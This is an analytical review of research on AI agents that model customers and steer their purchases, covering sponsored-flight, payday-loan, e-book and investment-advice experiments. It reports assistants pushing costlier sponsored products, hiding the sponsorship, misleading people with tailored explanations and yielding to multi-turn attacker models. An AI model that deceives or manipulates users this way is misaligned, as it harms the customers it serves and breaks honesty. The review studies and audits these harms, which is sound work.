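Some banks already let language models act as well as talk. Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, say that over 45% of financial institutions had deployed autonomous agents by 2025. Their examples are DaBai, from China Construction Bank, and KAI, from the software company Kasisto. They say such agents can operate other software and can handle outbound marketing and contract negotiation on their own. They cite no survey for the 45%, and "autonomous" could cover anything from a chatbot that reads out balances to one that moves money.

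*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Amazon, Expedia, Booking.com and Trip.com have all launched shopping or travel assistants, and that many such assistants recommend products from the firm's own platform. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) reports that the major AI companies have released shopping agents that work for the buyer, along with systems that let an agent pay.

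General-purpose assistants now carry advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended ads to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, and that OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Ads give both companies a financial incentive to favour advertisers in their assistants' answers, but these launches don't show that either assistant does so, because an ad can appear next to an answer without changing it.

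### A customer model made of text

The two banks studied by Theocharous and colleagues described each visitor with a list of numbers. A language-model agent can instead keep its customer model as ordinary text, in a stored profile, in notes from earlier conversations and in the current conversation. It rereads this text before each reply, so a firm can update the customer model by adding a sentence, without retraining. In principle the customer could read and correct the text, but she could not read what the language model infers from it, because nobody has to write those inferences down.

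Some shopping agents also learn from sales. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, describe a method developed at Renmin University of China and the retailer JD.com. Before each reply, the agent receives

$$C_t = [P_u;\, H_t;\, q_t;\, o_t] ,$$

where $P_u$ is the customer's profile, $H_t$ the conversation and searches so far, $q_t$ her latest request and $o_t$ the products that the search tool has just found. The profile has three parts: general facts about her, her recent preferences and a shopping memory.

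The first stage of training uses past conversations that ended in a purchase. The agent ranks the available products, and its reward depends on where it puts the one that the customer bought. If that product comes in position $k$ of the top ten, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)} ,$$

which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. A lower position earns nothing, and a badly formatted reply costs the agent a point.

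The second stage uses customers' replies to the agent. Suppose the agent recommends a large coffee machine and the customer replies that she has already mentioned her tiny kitchen. A second copy of the model receives this reply and a label for the type of complaint, and uses them to judge each word of the agent's answer. Training then moves the agent's word choices towards those of the second copy. One type of complaint concerns requirements the agent could have worked out from the profile, so the agent learns to infer things the customer has not said.

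Zhang and colleagues report that, on real shopping logs, their method gave better recommendations and more helpful replies than strong existing methods. Their use of complaints probably helps customers, since a complaint contains information that a click lacks. But neither stage measures whether a purchase was a good idea. The first leaves out every conversation in which the customer bought nothing, even when that was the best choice. The second discards cases in which the customer changes the subject or gives up. A customer who overpaid without noticing counts as a success, and a bank that trained a loan adviser this way would also count an unaffordable loan as a success.

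### Sponsored flights

Wu and colleagues gave 23 models the role of assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt named a few sponsoring airlines, chosen at random, and encouraged the model to favour them without requiring it to. A user then asked for help choosing between two similar flights, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700.

All but five of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These are no longer the companies' latest models, but they were far stronger than the ones Williams and colleagues trained.

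The models also treated customers differently according to clues about their income. The user's message included details from which a model could guess whether she was well off. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of privileged users and 49% of disadvantaged ones. An extra $700 does less damage to a rich person, but she gets nothing for it either. (Results for single models need some caution. The paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate for disadvantaged users as 27% in its introduction and 0% in its results.)

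In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models the user's wealth $w$, from $400 to $200,000, and the commission rate $r$, which was 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted the equation

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r c_s\right) ,$$

where $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and the ordinary flight, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The term $\alpha$ is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsor regardless of circumstances, $\beta$ is the weight it puts on the cost to the user, and $\gamma$ is the weight it puts on commission. A price difference of $700 is 175% of the poorest user's wealth and 0.35% of the richest user's.

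Most models had a high $\alpha$ and became less likely to recommend the sponsor as the cost to the user grew. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission. Naming a sponsor therefore seems to affect recommendations more than what the sponsor pays, although a model that nearly always recommends the sponsor can hardly do so more often when the commission rises. Reinforcement learning on revenue would reward an agent for following the commission closely.

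Even with information about the user's finances, the models recommended the more expensive flight in 21% of cases on average when she could afford only the cheaper one, and in 31.5% when she could afford neither.

Telling a model to put the customer first helped in many cases, but it made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini more likely to recommend the sponsored flight. They often recommended it more than 90% of the time even when the prompt told them to act only in the customer's interest. A bank that adds such an instruction would need to test it on the model it uses.

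### Steering without lying

In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor and asked the assistant to book the flight. Every model sometimes mentioned the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when GPT-5.1 mentioned the sponsored flight, it did not disclose the sponsorship in 81% to 99% of cases, depending on the user and on how much the model reasoned first. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the range was 95% to 100%.

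A bank that checked its assistant only for false claims would have approved all of these conversations. The results also make it hard to rank models by loyalty to the customer, because Claude 4.5 Opus was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight but among the most likely to hide who was paying.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The basic finding therefore isn't limited to one set of models or one research group.

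They also found that users could easily counter this for flights by first asking for a neutral comparison table. The open-weight models' average rate of recommending the sponsored flight then fell to 1%, and neither OpenAI model recommended it at all. However, this only helps customers who think to ask, and they are probably not the ones most at risk.

### Payday loans

In the most serious of these tests, the user is in financial distress and the assistant's prompt tells it to promote payday lenders, which offer short, very expensive loans. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 recommended such a loan 71% of the time. Maier and colleagues found promotions in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open-weight models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models.

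The second set of figures may be too high. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a sponsoring lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned the user against payday loans would have counted as promoting them. They read 30 replies and estimated that this error was below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to show that. Even if none of them was a warning, the true share of warnings could be close to 10%. The rate would still be very high after correcting for an error of that size.

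A comparison table is also less useful here, because the user has asked for help with money and may not realise that the answer contains a product to compare. Maier and colleagues conclude that only the model's safety training can help, but a bank could also keep payday lenders out of the prompt.

### From changed opinions to simulated purchases

Earlier research tested how well language models could persuade simulated customers. In 2024, Ramani, Karande and colleagues built a team of agents for banking, insurance and investment conversations. One agent talked to the customer while others advised it, moderated the exchange or tried to rescue a conversation that was going badly. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) report that the user's perspective changed in 71% of the financial applications tested in the 2024 study.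 This figure measures changes of view among simulated customers, so it doesn't show how many real people would buy or whether buying would benefit them.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) is a simulated travel market designed to let a company or regulator measure how far an assistant steers travellers towards products that earn commission. One language model sells packages of flights and hotels, and a second plays the traveller and reads the sales message.

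The study doesn't vary the size of the commission. The seller's prompt tells it to "maximize platform commission", and Liu compares its message with a plain template that states the package, the price, the commission rate and any extras. The traveller sees the same package both times. She rates how well it fits her, how much she trusts the message, how risky the purchase seems and how urgent it feels, each on a scale from −1 to 1. A fixed rule then decides whether she buys:

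$$(u-p) + \operatorname{clip}(\lambda m b,\ \pm \kappa b) \;\ge\; \tau b ,$$

$$m = 0.03\,\text{fit} + 0.015\,\text{trust} - 0.025\,\text{risk} + 0.01\,\text{urgency} .$$

Here $u$ is what the package is worth to her, $p$ is its price, $b$ is her budget, and $\tau$ is the gain she requires, as a share of her budget. The message contributes $\lambda m b$, which the "clip" limits to a share $\kappa$ of her budget. In the main test $\lambda$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.05.

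For example, a traveller has a budget of $2,000 and buys a package only if she gains at least $60 from it. The package is worth $20 more to her than it costs. She reads the template and gives it a trust score of 0.9 and zero for everything else. This adds $27, for a total of $47, so she declines. The sales message also raises her fit score to 0.5, which adds another $30 and brings the total to $77, so she buys.

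Liu used 143 pairs of messages about packages close to the traveller's limit. With Qwen2.5-14B as the traveller, acceptance rose from 49.0% under the template to 56.6% under the sales message, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. Twelve decisions changed from no to yes and one from yes to no. With Llama-3.1-8B the difference was 3.5 points, based on five changed decisions. All five favoured the seller, but if either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way by chance one time in 16. A later, larger run changed eight decisions out of 270, again all in the seller's favour, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

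Qwen2.5-7B was the only model used as the seller in these tests, and it did the job poorly. About 56% of its replies were refusals or hedges, such as a message that it had found nothing suitable. Liu also tried Llama-3.1-8B as the seller, but its messages had a median length of six words and usually contained internal product codes. A change to the prompt fixed this, but Liu did not then run the steering test with Llama.

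The comparison can't isolate the effect of commission, because a message written to help the traveller would also have been warmer than a bare template and might have raised acceptance as much. Liu also had the seller write messages under an instruction to maximise the traveller's welfare, but did not use them in this test. Comparing those messages with the ones written for commission would give a better estimate of the commission instruction's effect.

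TourMart shows the traveller the same package in both cases, so it also can't detect the most obvious kind of steering, in which a seller picks a worse package because it pays the seller more. A changed decision isn't necessarily harmful either. The traveller in the example is still $20 better off for buying, so the change did no harm unless a better package was available.

Liu suggests that a compliance report could include the wording "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That wording would mislead a company's board, because the figure counts acceptances, not recommendations, and applies only to travellers who were already close to buying.

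The tests give only weak evidence that steering works better when the seller knows more about the traveller. The Qwen traveller's acceptance rose by 14.5 points when the information about her preferences was most reliable, by 6.5 points when it was least reliable, and not at all in between. Each group had only 42 to 55 pairs, so the pattern could easily be noise.

### Integrity towards whom?

Ding and colleagues built CNFinBench, a set of tests for financial agents that covers expertise, autonomy and integrity. Most of the integrity tests measure an agent's knowledge of the regulations, or check whether it spots payment fraud and refuses to help somebody break the rules. They don't check whether it is honest with customers.

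In the most demanding integrity tests, one language model attacks another over four turns. The attacker reads each reply and then chooses its next tactic, such as urgency, a claim of authority or a softer tone. Depending on the test, it tries to get help with a crime, gain access it shouldn't have, or distort the agent's financial judgement. Across 22 models, average violations rose by 159% in the second round. This suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety, although the percentage alone doesn't show how common violations were initially.

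If one of these attacks succeeds, the agent could give a stranger a customer's data or money. Customers may also be harmed if an agent makes a mistake halfway through a transfer, and in the tests of complete tasks, scores fell by 15.4 when models moved from single steps to a full chain of actions. But in the integrity tests, the person talking to the agent is usually the threat, and the bank is the party to be protected. An agent could pass all the integrity tests and still recommend whichever legal loan earned the bank the most.

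### When both sides have an agent

A customer might protect herself by using her own agent, but this works only if the agent is good enough. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study of negotiation between agents in consumer markets, finds that people whose agents are less capable than the other side's face significant financial losses.

A customer whose agent bargains badly can lose in two ways. Suppose a shop would sell an item for £60 and a customer would pay up to £100. A weak agent might agree to £90 where a better one would have got £80, so the customer gains £10 less than she could have. It might also agree to £110, which leaves her £10 worse off than if she had bought nothing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that in bargaining between firms, more capable models capture more of the available gain and more reliably avoid deals that their own side should refuse. A bank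 can choose the model it uses against thousands of customers, while many customers will probably use whichever one is free.

A capable agent can still reveal private information about the consumer it represents. Alavi and Nozari had one language model shop for headphones on a consumer's behalf and another sell them. In half of the 720 conversations, they told the buyer's agent the most the consumer would pay, between $50 and $500, and instructed it to keep the figure secret. In the other half, they gave it only a description of the consumer, such as "a mid-career consultant who travels frequently". A third model then estimated the consumer's limit from the conversation.

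The agent revealed much more when it was given a description of the consumer than when it was given a secret number. For each extra dollar that the described consumer was willing to pay, the estimate rose by a dollar on average, compared with 21 cents for the secret number. Removing every mention of the consumer's job and lifestyle from the conversations only lowered the rise to 93 cents, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still gave the consumer's willingness to pay away. An agent that shops faithfully for a cautious student behaves like one, and Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction to keep quiet can prevent this.

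The result was near-perfect partly because the researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular price level. The third model was therefore partly recovering their idea of what a consultant or a student would spend. Its estimate might be wrong for a frugal consultant. The experiment also measured only the model's estimates, not prices that a seller charged because of them.

Sellers can also influence a buyer's agent through what they put on the page. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that invented claims of clinical evidence reliably persuade models to recommend a product over a better-known brand. These claims had about the same effect as adding 0.17 points to the product's rating. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models that operate websites for a user, and found them highly susceptible to nudges designed for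 people. More reasoning changed which nudges worked but did not make the models immune, and it mainly helped the largest models resist pre-selected options. The owners of smaller models may therefore lose out here too.

Delegating a search to an AI agent does have advantages. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, find that AI agents search more extensively than people do and are less likely to skip an offer because it is low on the page. A seller would therefore gain less by putting its most profitable product at the top.

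### From a recommendation to a loss

An audit of this kind usually measures how often a model recommends the wrong product, but a customer's loss also depends on whether she follows the advice. The sponsored flight cost about $750 more on average. If an assistant recommends it half the time and every customer follows the advice, the average loss is $375. If one customer in ten follows it and the rest take the cheaper flight, the average loss is $37.50. Using language models to play the customer can't show how often real customers would follow the advice. Experiments with real shoppers choosing e-books have found that sponsorship in a chatbot can change what people select, but people may be warier when choosing a mortgage.

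Even the rate of bad recommendations is hard to measure. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify many of the replies, as did Maier and colleagues, who reported two errors in their first attempts. In one, the output limit was too short for the classifier to finish its reasoning, so it returned no verdict, and the measured share of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when it should have been around 65%. In the other, the classifier had access to the tested model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of concealment was 3% instead of about 96%. A bank or supervisor that made either mistake would have approved an assistant that was steering its customers.

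A correct result can also go out of date. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight less often than they expected from the original study, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in between. A bank's assistant can change more often than the model, because the bank can rewrite the prompt, add a product or store a new note about a customer at any time. Outside researchers have to invent all three, so their results don't show how often any particular bank's assistant steers its customers. The bank would have to run the tests on its own prompts and customer notes to find out.

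## Controlled experiments with people

Researchers can test whether an agent changes people's choices by randomly assigning people to different agents and comparing what they choose. Most of these experiments involve small stakes or imaginary purchases, so they are better evidence that an agent can influence choices than of how much money people would lose.

### A network that learns how people choose

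*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes the clearest case of software learning a model of people and then using it against them. The researchers trained two pieces of software, one after the other.

The first was a model of human choice, which they call the learner model. It is a recurrent neural network, meaning that it processes events in order and carries a memory from each step to the next. At each step of a game, it received the person's last choice, the reward that followed and whatever was now on the screen. It updated its memory and gave a probability, $\pi$, for each possible next choice. Training minimised

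$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^n_t(a^n_t) ,$$

where $a^n_t$ is the choice that person $n$ actually made at step $t$ and $\Theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. If the network had given the actual choice a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the total. If it had given 0.1, the step adds 2.3. The network's memory held at most ten numbers. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already used such networks to predict the choices of 67 patients with depression and 34 healthy people.

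The second piece of software was the adversary, a reinforcement learning agent that controlled the rewards or the order of events in the game. It needed far more practice than human volunteers could give it, so it practised on the learner model. The researchers then tested it on new people recruited online. In two of the three games, the learner model followed each person's choices and passed its memory to the adversary. That memory is a customer model in the sense used here.

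A bank already has the data for the first step, building the learner model. Dezfouli and colleagues count it as an advantage that this model needs only records of ordinary behaviour, collected when nobody was trying to manipulate anyone.

### Three games

| Game | People the model learned from | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the adversary's target, against 50% for no preference |
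| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | The selfish adversary earned more, and the fair one narrowed the gap in earnings |

In the first game, people repeatedly picked the left or the right square and saw a smiley face if that square paid out. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people favour one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It placed the target's rewards on rounds when the person was likely to pick the target, and the other square's rewards on rounds when the person was unlikely to pick that square.

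The 70% figure measures a change in behaviour, not a loss. Each square held 25 rewards, so someone who picked at random would expect to collect 25, and so would someone who picked the target 70% of the time at moments unrelated to the rewards.

Knowing how people learn made the attack more effective. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary on simulated Q-learning agents and tested it on the network that imitated people. It got the network to choose the target 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on human data. This simulated comparison shows the value of understanding people in general, but not how much the adversary gained from following one particular person.

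The second game had 350 rounds. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and couldn't see how each person was doing. It placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Errors rose by 23%, or only about two extra mistakes per person. A bank that controlled only the timing of its messages would have a similar opportunity to induce mistakes.

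The third game most resembles a relationship with a bank. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of that. The experimenter tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which decided how much to pay back. If the person invested 10 units and the adversary returned a third of the 30 it received, both ended the round with 20.

The selfish adversary repaid people generously at first, cut its payments sharply once they trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The fair adversary used the same learner model for the opposite purpose, as in the Augsburg design. It was trained with a different reward and ended with a smaller gap between its own earnings and the person's.

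### Looking for manipulation in a log of choices

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives another account of how such attacks work. The researchers used even smaller networks, with four memory units, for a two-option game and a press-or-hold-back game. With so few units, they could work out the point where a network's preference settles if the same event keeps happening, which they call an attractor.

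When an option in the two-option game kept paying nothing, the resting point was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under the adversary's. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing that option again, the probability rises from 44% to 75%, so people who had faced the adversary would keep going back to an option that had stopped paying.

George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes a person's whole pattern of response rather than pushing each choice separately. Dezfouli and colleagues had described tactics that change from round to round, but the two accounts are compatible because a series of small tactics could produce the new pattern. A less interesting possibility is that a network fitted to the choices of people who play against an adversary settles into a different pattern partly because it learned from unusual sequences of rewards.

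The paper proposes an audit based on this result. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's log, calculate the resting point, and flag anyone who had drifted outside the range that is normal without manipulation. This is attractive because the auditor wouldn't need the firm's code, prompts or stated intentions.

It is hard to establish what is normal, because a bank that adapts its offers to every customer has no unaffected group for comparison unless it keeps some customers on random offers, as the two banks in the 2015 study did. False alarms would also be common: if the normal range covers 95% of unaffected people, an audit of a million unaffected customers would flag 50,000 of them. The method would probably work better for comparing an adaptive group with a random one than for judging individuals. A customer's resting point could also drift because she has discovered that a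 savings account suits her.

George and colleagues also report that a person's resting point beforehand predicts how far the adversary will move her, with a correlation of −0.60, which would account for about a third of the differences in how far people move. They present this as a way to identify people at risk before manipulation starts, but a seller could use the same score to decide whom to target.

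### Explanations fitted to the reader

An agent can also use a model of people to choose which reasons it gives them. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people who each made 15 decisions with help from an AI. The four tasks were to guess whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, guess whether a defendant would reoffend, spot biased texts, and spot toxic texts. For each case, people saw the AI's prediction and an explanation that listed how much each fact counted for or against it.

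The researchers first fitted a small neural network to the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task. It predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly. They then searched for a false explanation, $e'$, that would make a chosen decision $\hat y$ as likely as possible:

$$\max_{e'} \; P(\text{person decides } \hat y \mid x, y^m, e') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big) = y^m .$$

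Here $x$ is the case and $y^m$ is the AI's prediction, either 1 or −1. The condition ensures that the false explanation still appears to support the unchanged prediction.

Nearly 1,200 people took part in the main experiments. In one version, the false explanations were meant to make people rate men as high earners and women as low earners, or black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to. Their decisions were significantly less fair than those of people who saw genuine explanations. In another version, the researchers used the method to steer people towards better decisions, and performance improved in most tasks. In both versions, people generally noticed nothing wrong with the explanations.

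A bank could use this method by showing the same loan to the same customers and changing only the reasons it gives, so an inspector who checked the recommendations would find no difference. However, Li and Yin's participants were judging strangers for a bonus of at most $1, and people may read an explanation more carefully when the loan is their own.

*Learning to Lie* (2026) extends the idea to groups. An AI assistant joined three people in a trivia game, learned how their trust in it changed, and used what it learned to mislead them. The assistant harmed the team both when its model of trust came from the literature and when the model was learned from data.

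### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

A seller's chatbot usually controls less than these adversaries did. It can decide which products to show and what to say about them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much this influences people's choices in a study of 2,012 American e-book readers. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle books, with an average price of $7.40, and picked one to receive after the study.

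The software secretly made a fifth of the products sponsored, at random. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and somebody who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time. There were five conditions:

- People used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first.
- People talked to a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
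- The chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- The chatbot had the same instructions, but people received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- The chatbot had instructions to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of model made no significant difference.

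| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

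Moving from search to chat made little difference on its own, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by another 34 percentage points. This happened even though nobody had given the chatbot a profile of the customer and no sponsor had picked books to suit them.

The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by neglecting the alternatives. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly. Clearly false claims were rare, so a check for lies would have missed most of the steering, as in the tests with sponsored flights.

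Salvi and colleagues estimated which of the chatbot's tactics were associated with success. Adding caveats to the alternatives had the strongest association, at about 21 percentage points, followed by flat descriptions at 19 and personal appeals at 12. These figures don't prove that the tactics caused the choices, because the chatbot decided when to use each one. For example, it may have made more personal appeals to customers who were already interested.

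### What the dollar test can show

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the persuaded people were genuinely convinced, because people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have readily taken the money.

The test is a good idea because it replaces a rating with a choice that has consequences. But it can't detect the loss that matters most here, which is that the chatbot may lead a reader to a worse book than she would have found otherwise. Suppose she would have found a book worth $4 to her, and the chatbot talks her into one worth $2. She would keep either book, so the test shows no harm, although she is $2 worse off. The researchers would have to offer to swap her book for the one she would otherwise have chosen.

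The test also shows that most people cared little about the outcome. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book that cost over seven dollars on average. People may be easy to steer when they barely mind which product they get, so we can't assume the 61% applies to choosing a mortgage.

Salvi and colleagues then told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. In the persuasion conditions, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The share fell less with the neutral chatbot and hardly at all with the search page, which suggests that people resent being steered by a chatbot more than by a list of results.

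### What people noticed, and whether it helped

The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if the person reported no bias. Low scores came mostly from people who noticed no bias. In the main persuasion condition, only 22% reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the books they named.

Labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 points. Going by the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one, so the result doesn't show that labels do nothing. The labelled group also took part two to three weeks after the unlabelled one, so people were not randomly assigned between those two groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that such labels are far from sufficient, which seems right, since even a fall of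 12 points would leave almost half of people choosing a sponsored book.

The low detection score with labels is harder to interpret. A participant who saw the labels and thought the shop was being open about its promotions might well have answered that it wasn't biased, which would have scored zero.

In an earlier experiment, more participants noticed that they were being steered, but resistance was not much higher. In Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, an assistant built on GPT-4 discussed two products with each participant and tried to steer an imaginary purchase towards one of them, under instructions not to lie. About 61% of participants noticed the attempt. About 36% of choices would have changed if the assistant had favoured the other product, and the effect was weaker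 but still significant among participants who had noticed.

That 36% and the one in three from the bookshop measure different effects. Werner and colleagues compared a push towards one product with a push towards the other, while the bookshop figure compares persuasion with a neutral chatbot. If the two pushes in Werner's study were equally strong, each would have moved about 18% of people compared with no push, so the effect in the bookshop was probably about twice as large.

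### Conversations that led to worse choices

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people options that would clearly hurt them, whereas a randomly sponsored book is no worse than any other. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three agents, all based on GPT-4o, with an average of 39 people in each of the six groups.

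The financial decisions were about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. People read about an imaginary customer's needs and budget, then rated four options. One met the customer's needs. The other three were a suspiciously cheap product that probably didn't exist, an overpriced one with unnecessary features, and one with a low initial price but a subscription that took the total over budget. The last closely resembles the credit card in the two-offer example.

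People talked with one of three agents for at least ten turns, then rated the options again. The neutral agent had instructions to help. The manipulative agent earned 100 points if the person favoured one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third agent had the same goal as the manipulative one, and also had a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

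| Agent | Moved to a harmful option, financial | Moved to the best option, financial | Moved to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative with techniques | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent in financial decisions and 62.3% for the first manipulative agent. Those figures would give a Cohen's $h$ (a measure of the distance between two percentages) of about 0.54, but the paper reports 0.68, which fits the figures in the table. Either pair shows a large effect.

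The list of techniques did not raise these rates, so a firm could cause harm without an expert in persuasion. In the financial decisions, 87% of people who used the first manipulative agent still described it as helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

People who talked with the neutral agent also moved to a harmful option in more than a quarter of financial decisions. Sabour and colleagues suspect that biases in the model caused this. People may also have changed their minds because they had little reason to keep their first rating. They were deciding for an invented customer, the products had no brand names, and they had nothing to lose.

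People are probably easier to sway in this imaginary setting than they would be with their own money. But the researchers also excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, which removes many of the vulnerable customers a bank would have to worry about. People with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to a harmful financial option. So were unemployed people and those who trusted AI more, but those two results could easily be due to chance.

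### Advisers whose advice an expert could mark

Most experiments on sales can't measure whether a customer made a good choice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) solved this by asking 64 people to play investors whose needs the researchers had written down, such as steady dividends from established companies. A financial expert scored each share from 0 to 3 by how many of the investor's three preferences it met. The researchers judged the AI adviser by how closely each participant's ranking of the shares matched the expert's.

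The adviser first interviewed the participant, who had read a short story about the investor but not a list of preferences. It then discussed one share at a time. Some participants compared an adviser that used the interview results with one that did not. The others compared an outgoing, agreeable and open adviser with a reserved and conscientious one.

The advisers often matched human advisers at finding out what an investor wanted, but they had difficulty when the investor's needs conflicted. Personalised advice improved people's choices when the interview had gone well, but after a poor interview it had little effect or even pushed them towards unsuitable shares. The advisers had nothing to sell, so this harm came from a wrong model of the customer.

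Participants preferred the outgoing adviser, were more satisfied with it and felt more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice. A bank that trained its adviser on satisfaction ratings could end up with one that customers liked but that left them worse off. The size of these effects is uncertain because the 64 participants were split between two comparisons. The participants were also playing a role, and may have judged the adviser by its manner because the money wasn't theirs.

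### How much personal data adds

None of these sales experiments isolates the benefit of knowing the customer, because all three agents in the study by Sabour and colleagues received the participant's personality scores and none of the bookshop's chatbots received a profile. Researchers disagree about whether personal data makes a message much more persuasive than a strong message written for everyone.

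Some studies find that tailoring messages to the recipient makes them more persuasive. According to the review in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), Matz and colleagues found in four studies that messages from ChatGPT worked better when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. The same review reports that GPT-4, when given some demographic facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human debater in about two-thirds of trials.

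In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. The chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size in half of the conversations, but people didn't know this during their first two. In those two, they rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across all conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 with the data and 12 of the 46 without it.

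But only the chatbot with the sensor data had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It also asked fewer questions. The improvement might therefore have come from a more assertive style rather than from the sensor data. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate would help to settle this.

Other studies find little benefit from personalizing messages. According to Meguellati and colleagues, Argyle and colleagues measured only modest gains from personalized messages over a well-written general one, and Hackenburg and colleagues found limited average gains from fitting political messages to the reader. Wei and colleagues cite large studies in which microtargeting (fitting messages to narrow groups or individuals) added little to strong generic prompts.

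Meguellati and colleagues ran two experiments comparing advertisements written by a language model with advertisements written by people. In the first, 400 people saw advertisements that matched their personality and chose the model's 51.1% of the time. In the second, 800 people saw advertisements based on general principles such as authority and scarcity, and chose the model's 59.1% of the time. The larger gap in the second experiment doesn't show that general appeals work better than personal ones, because neither experiment compared the two.

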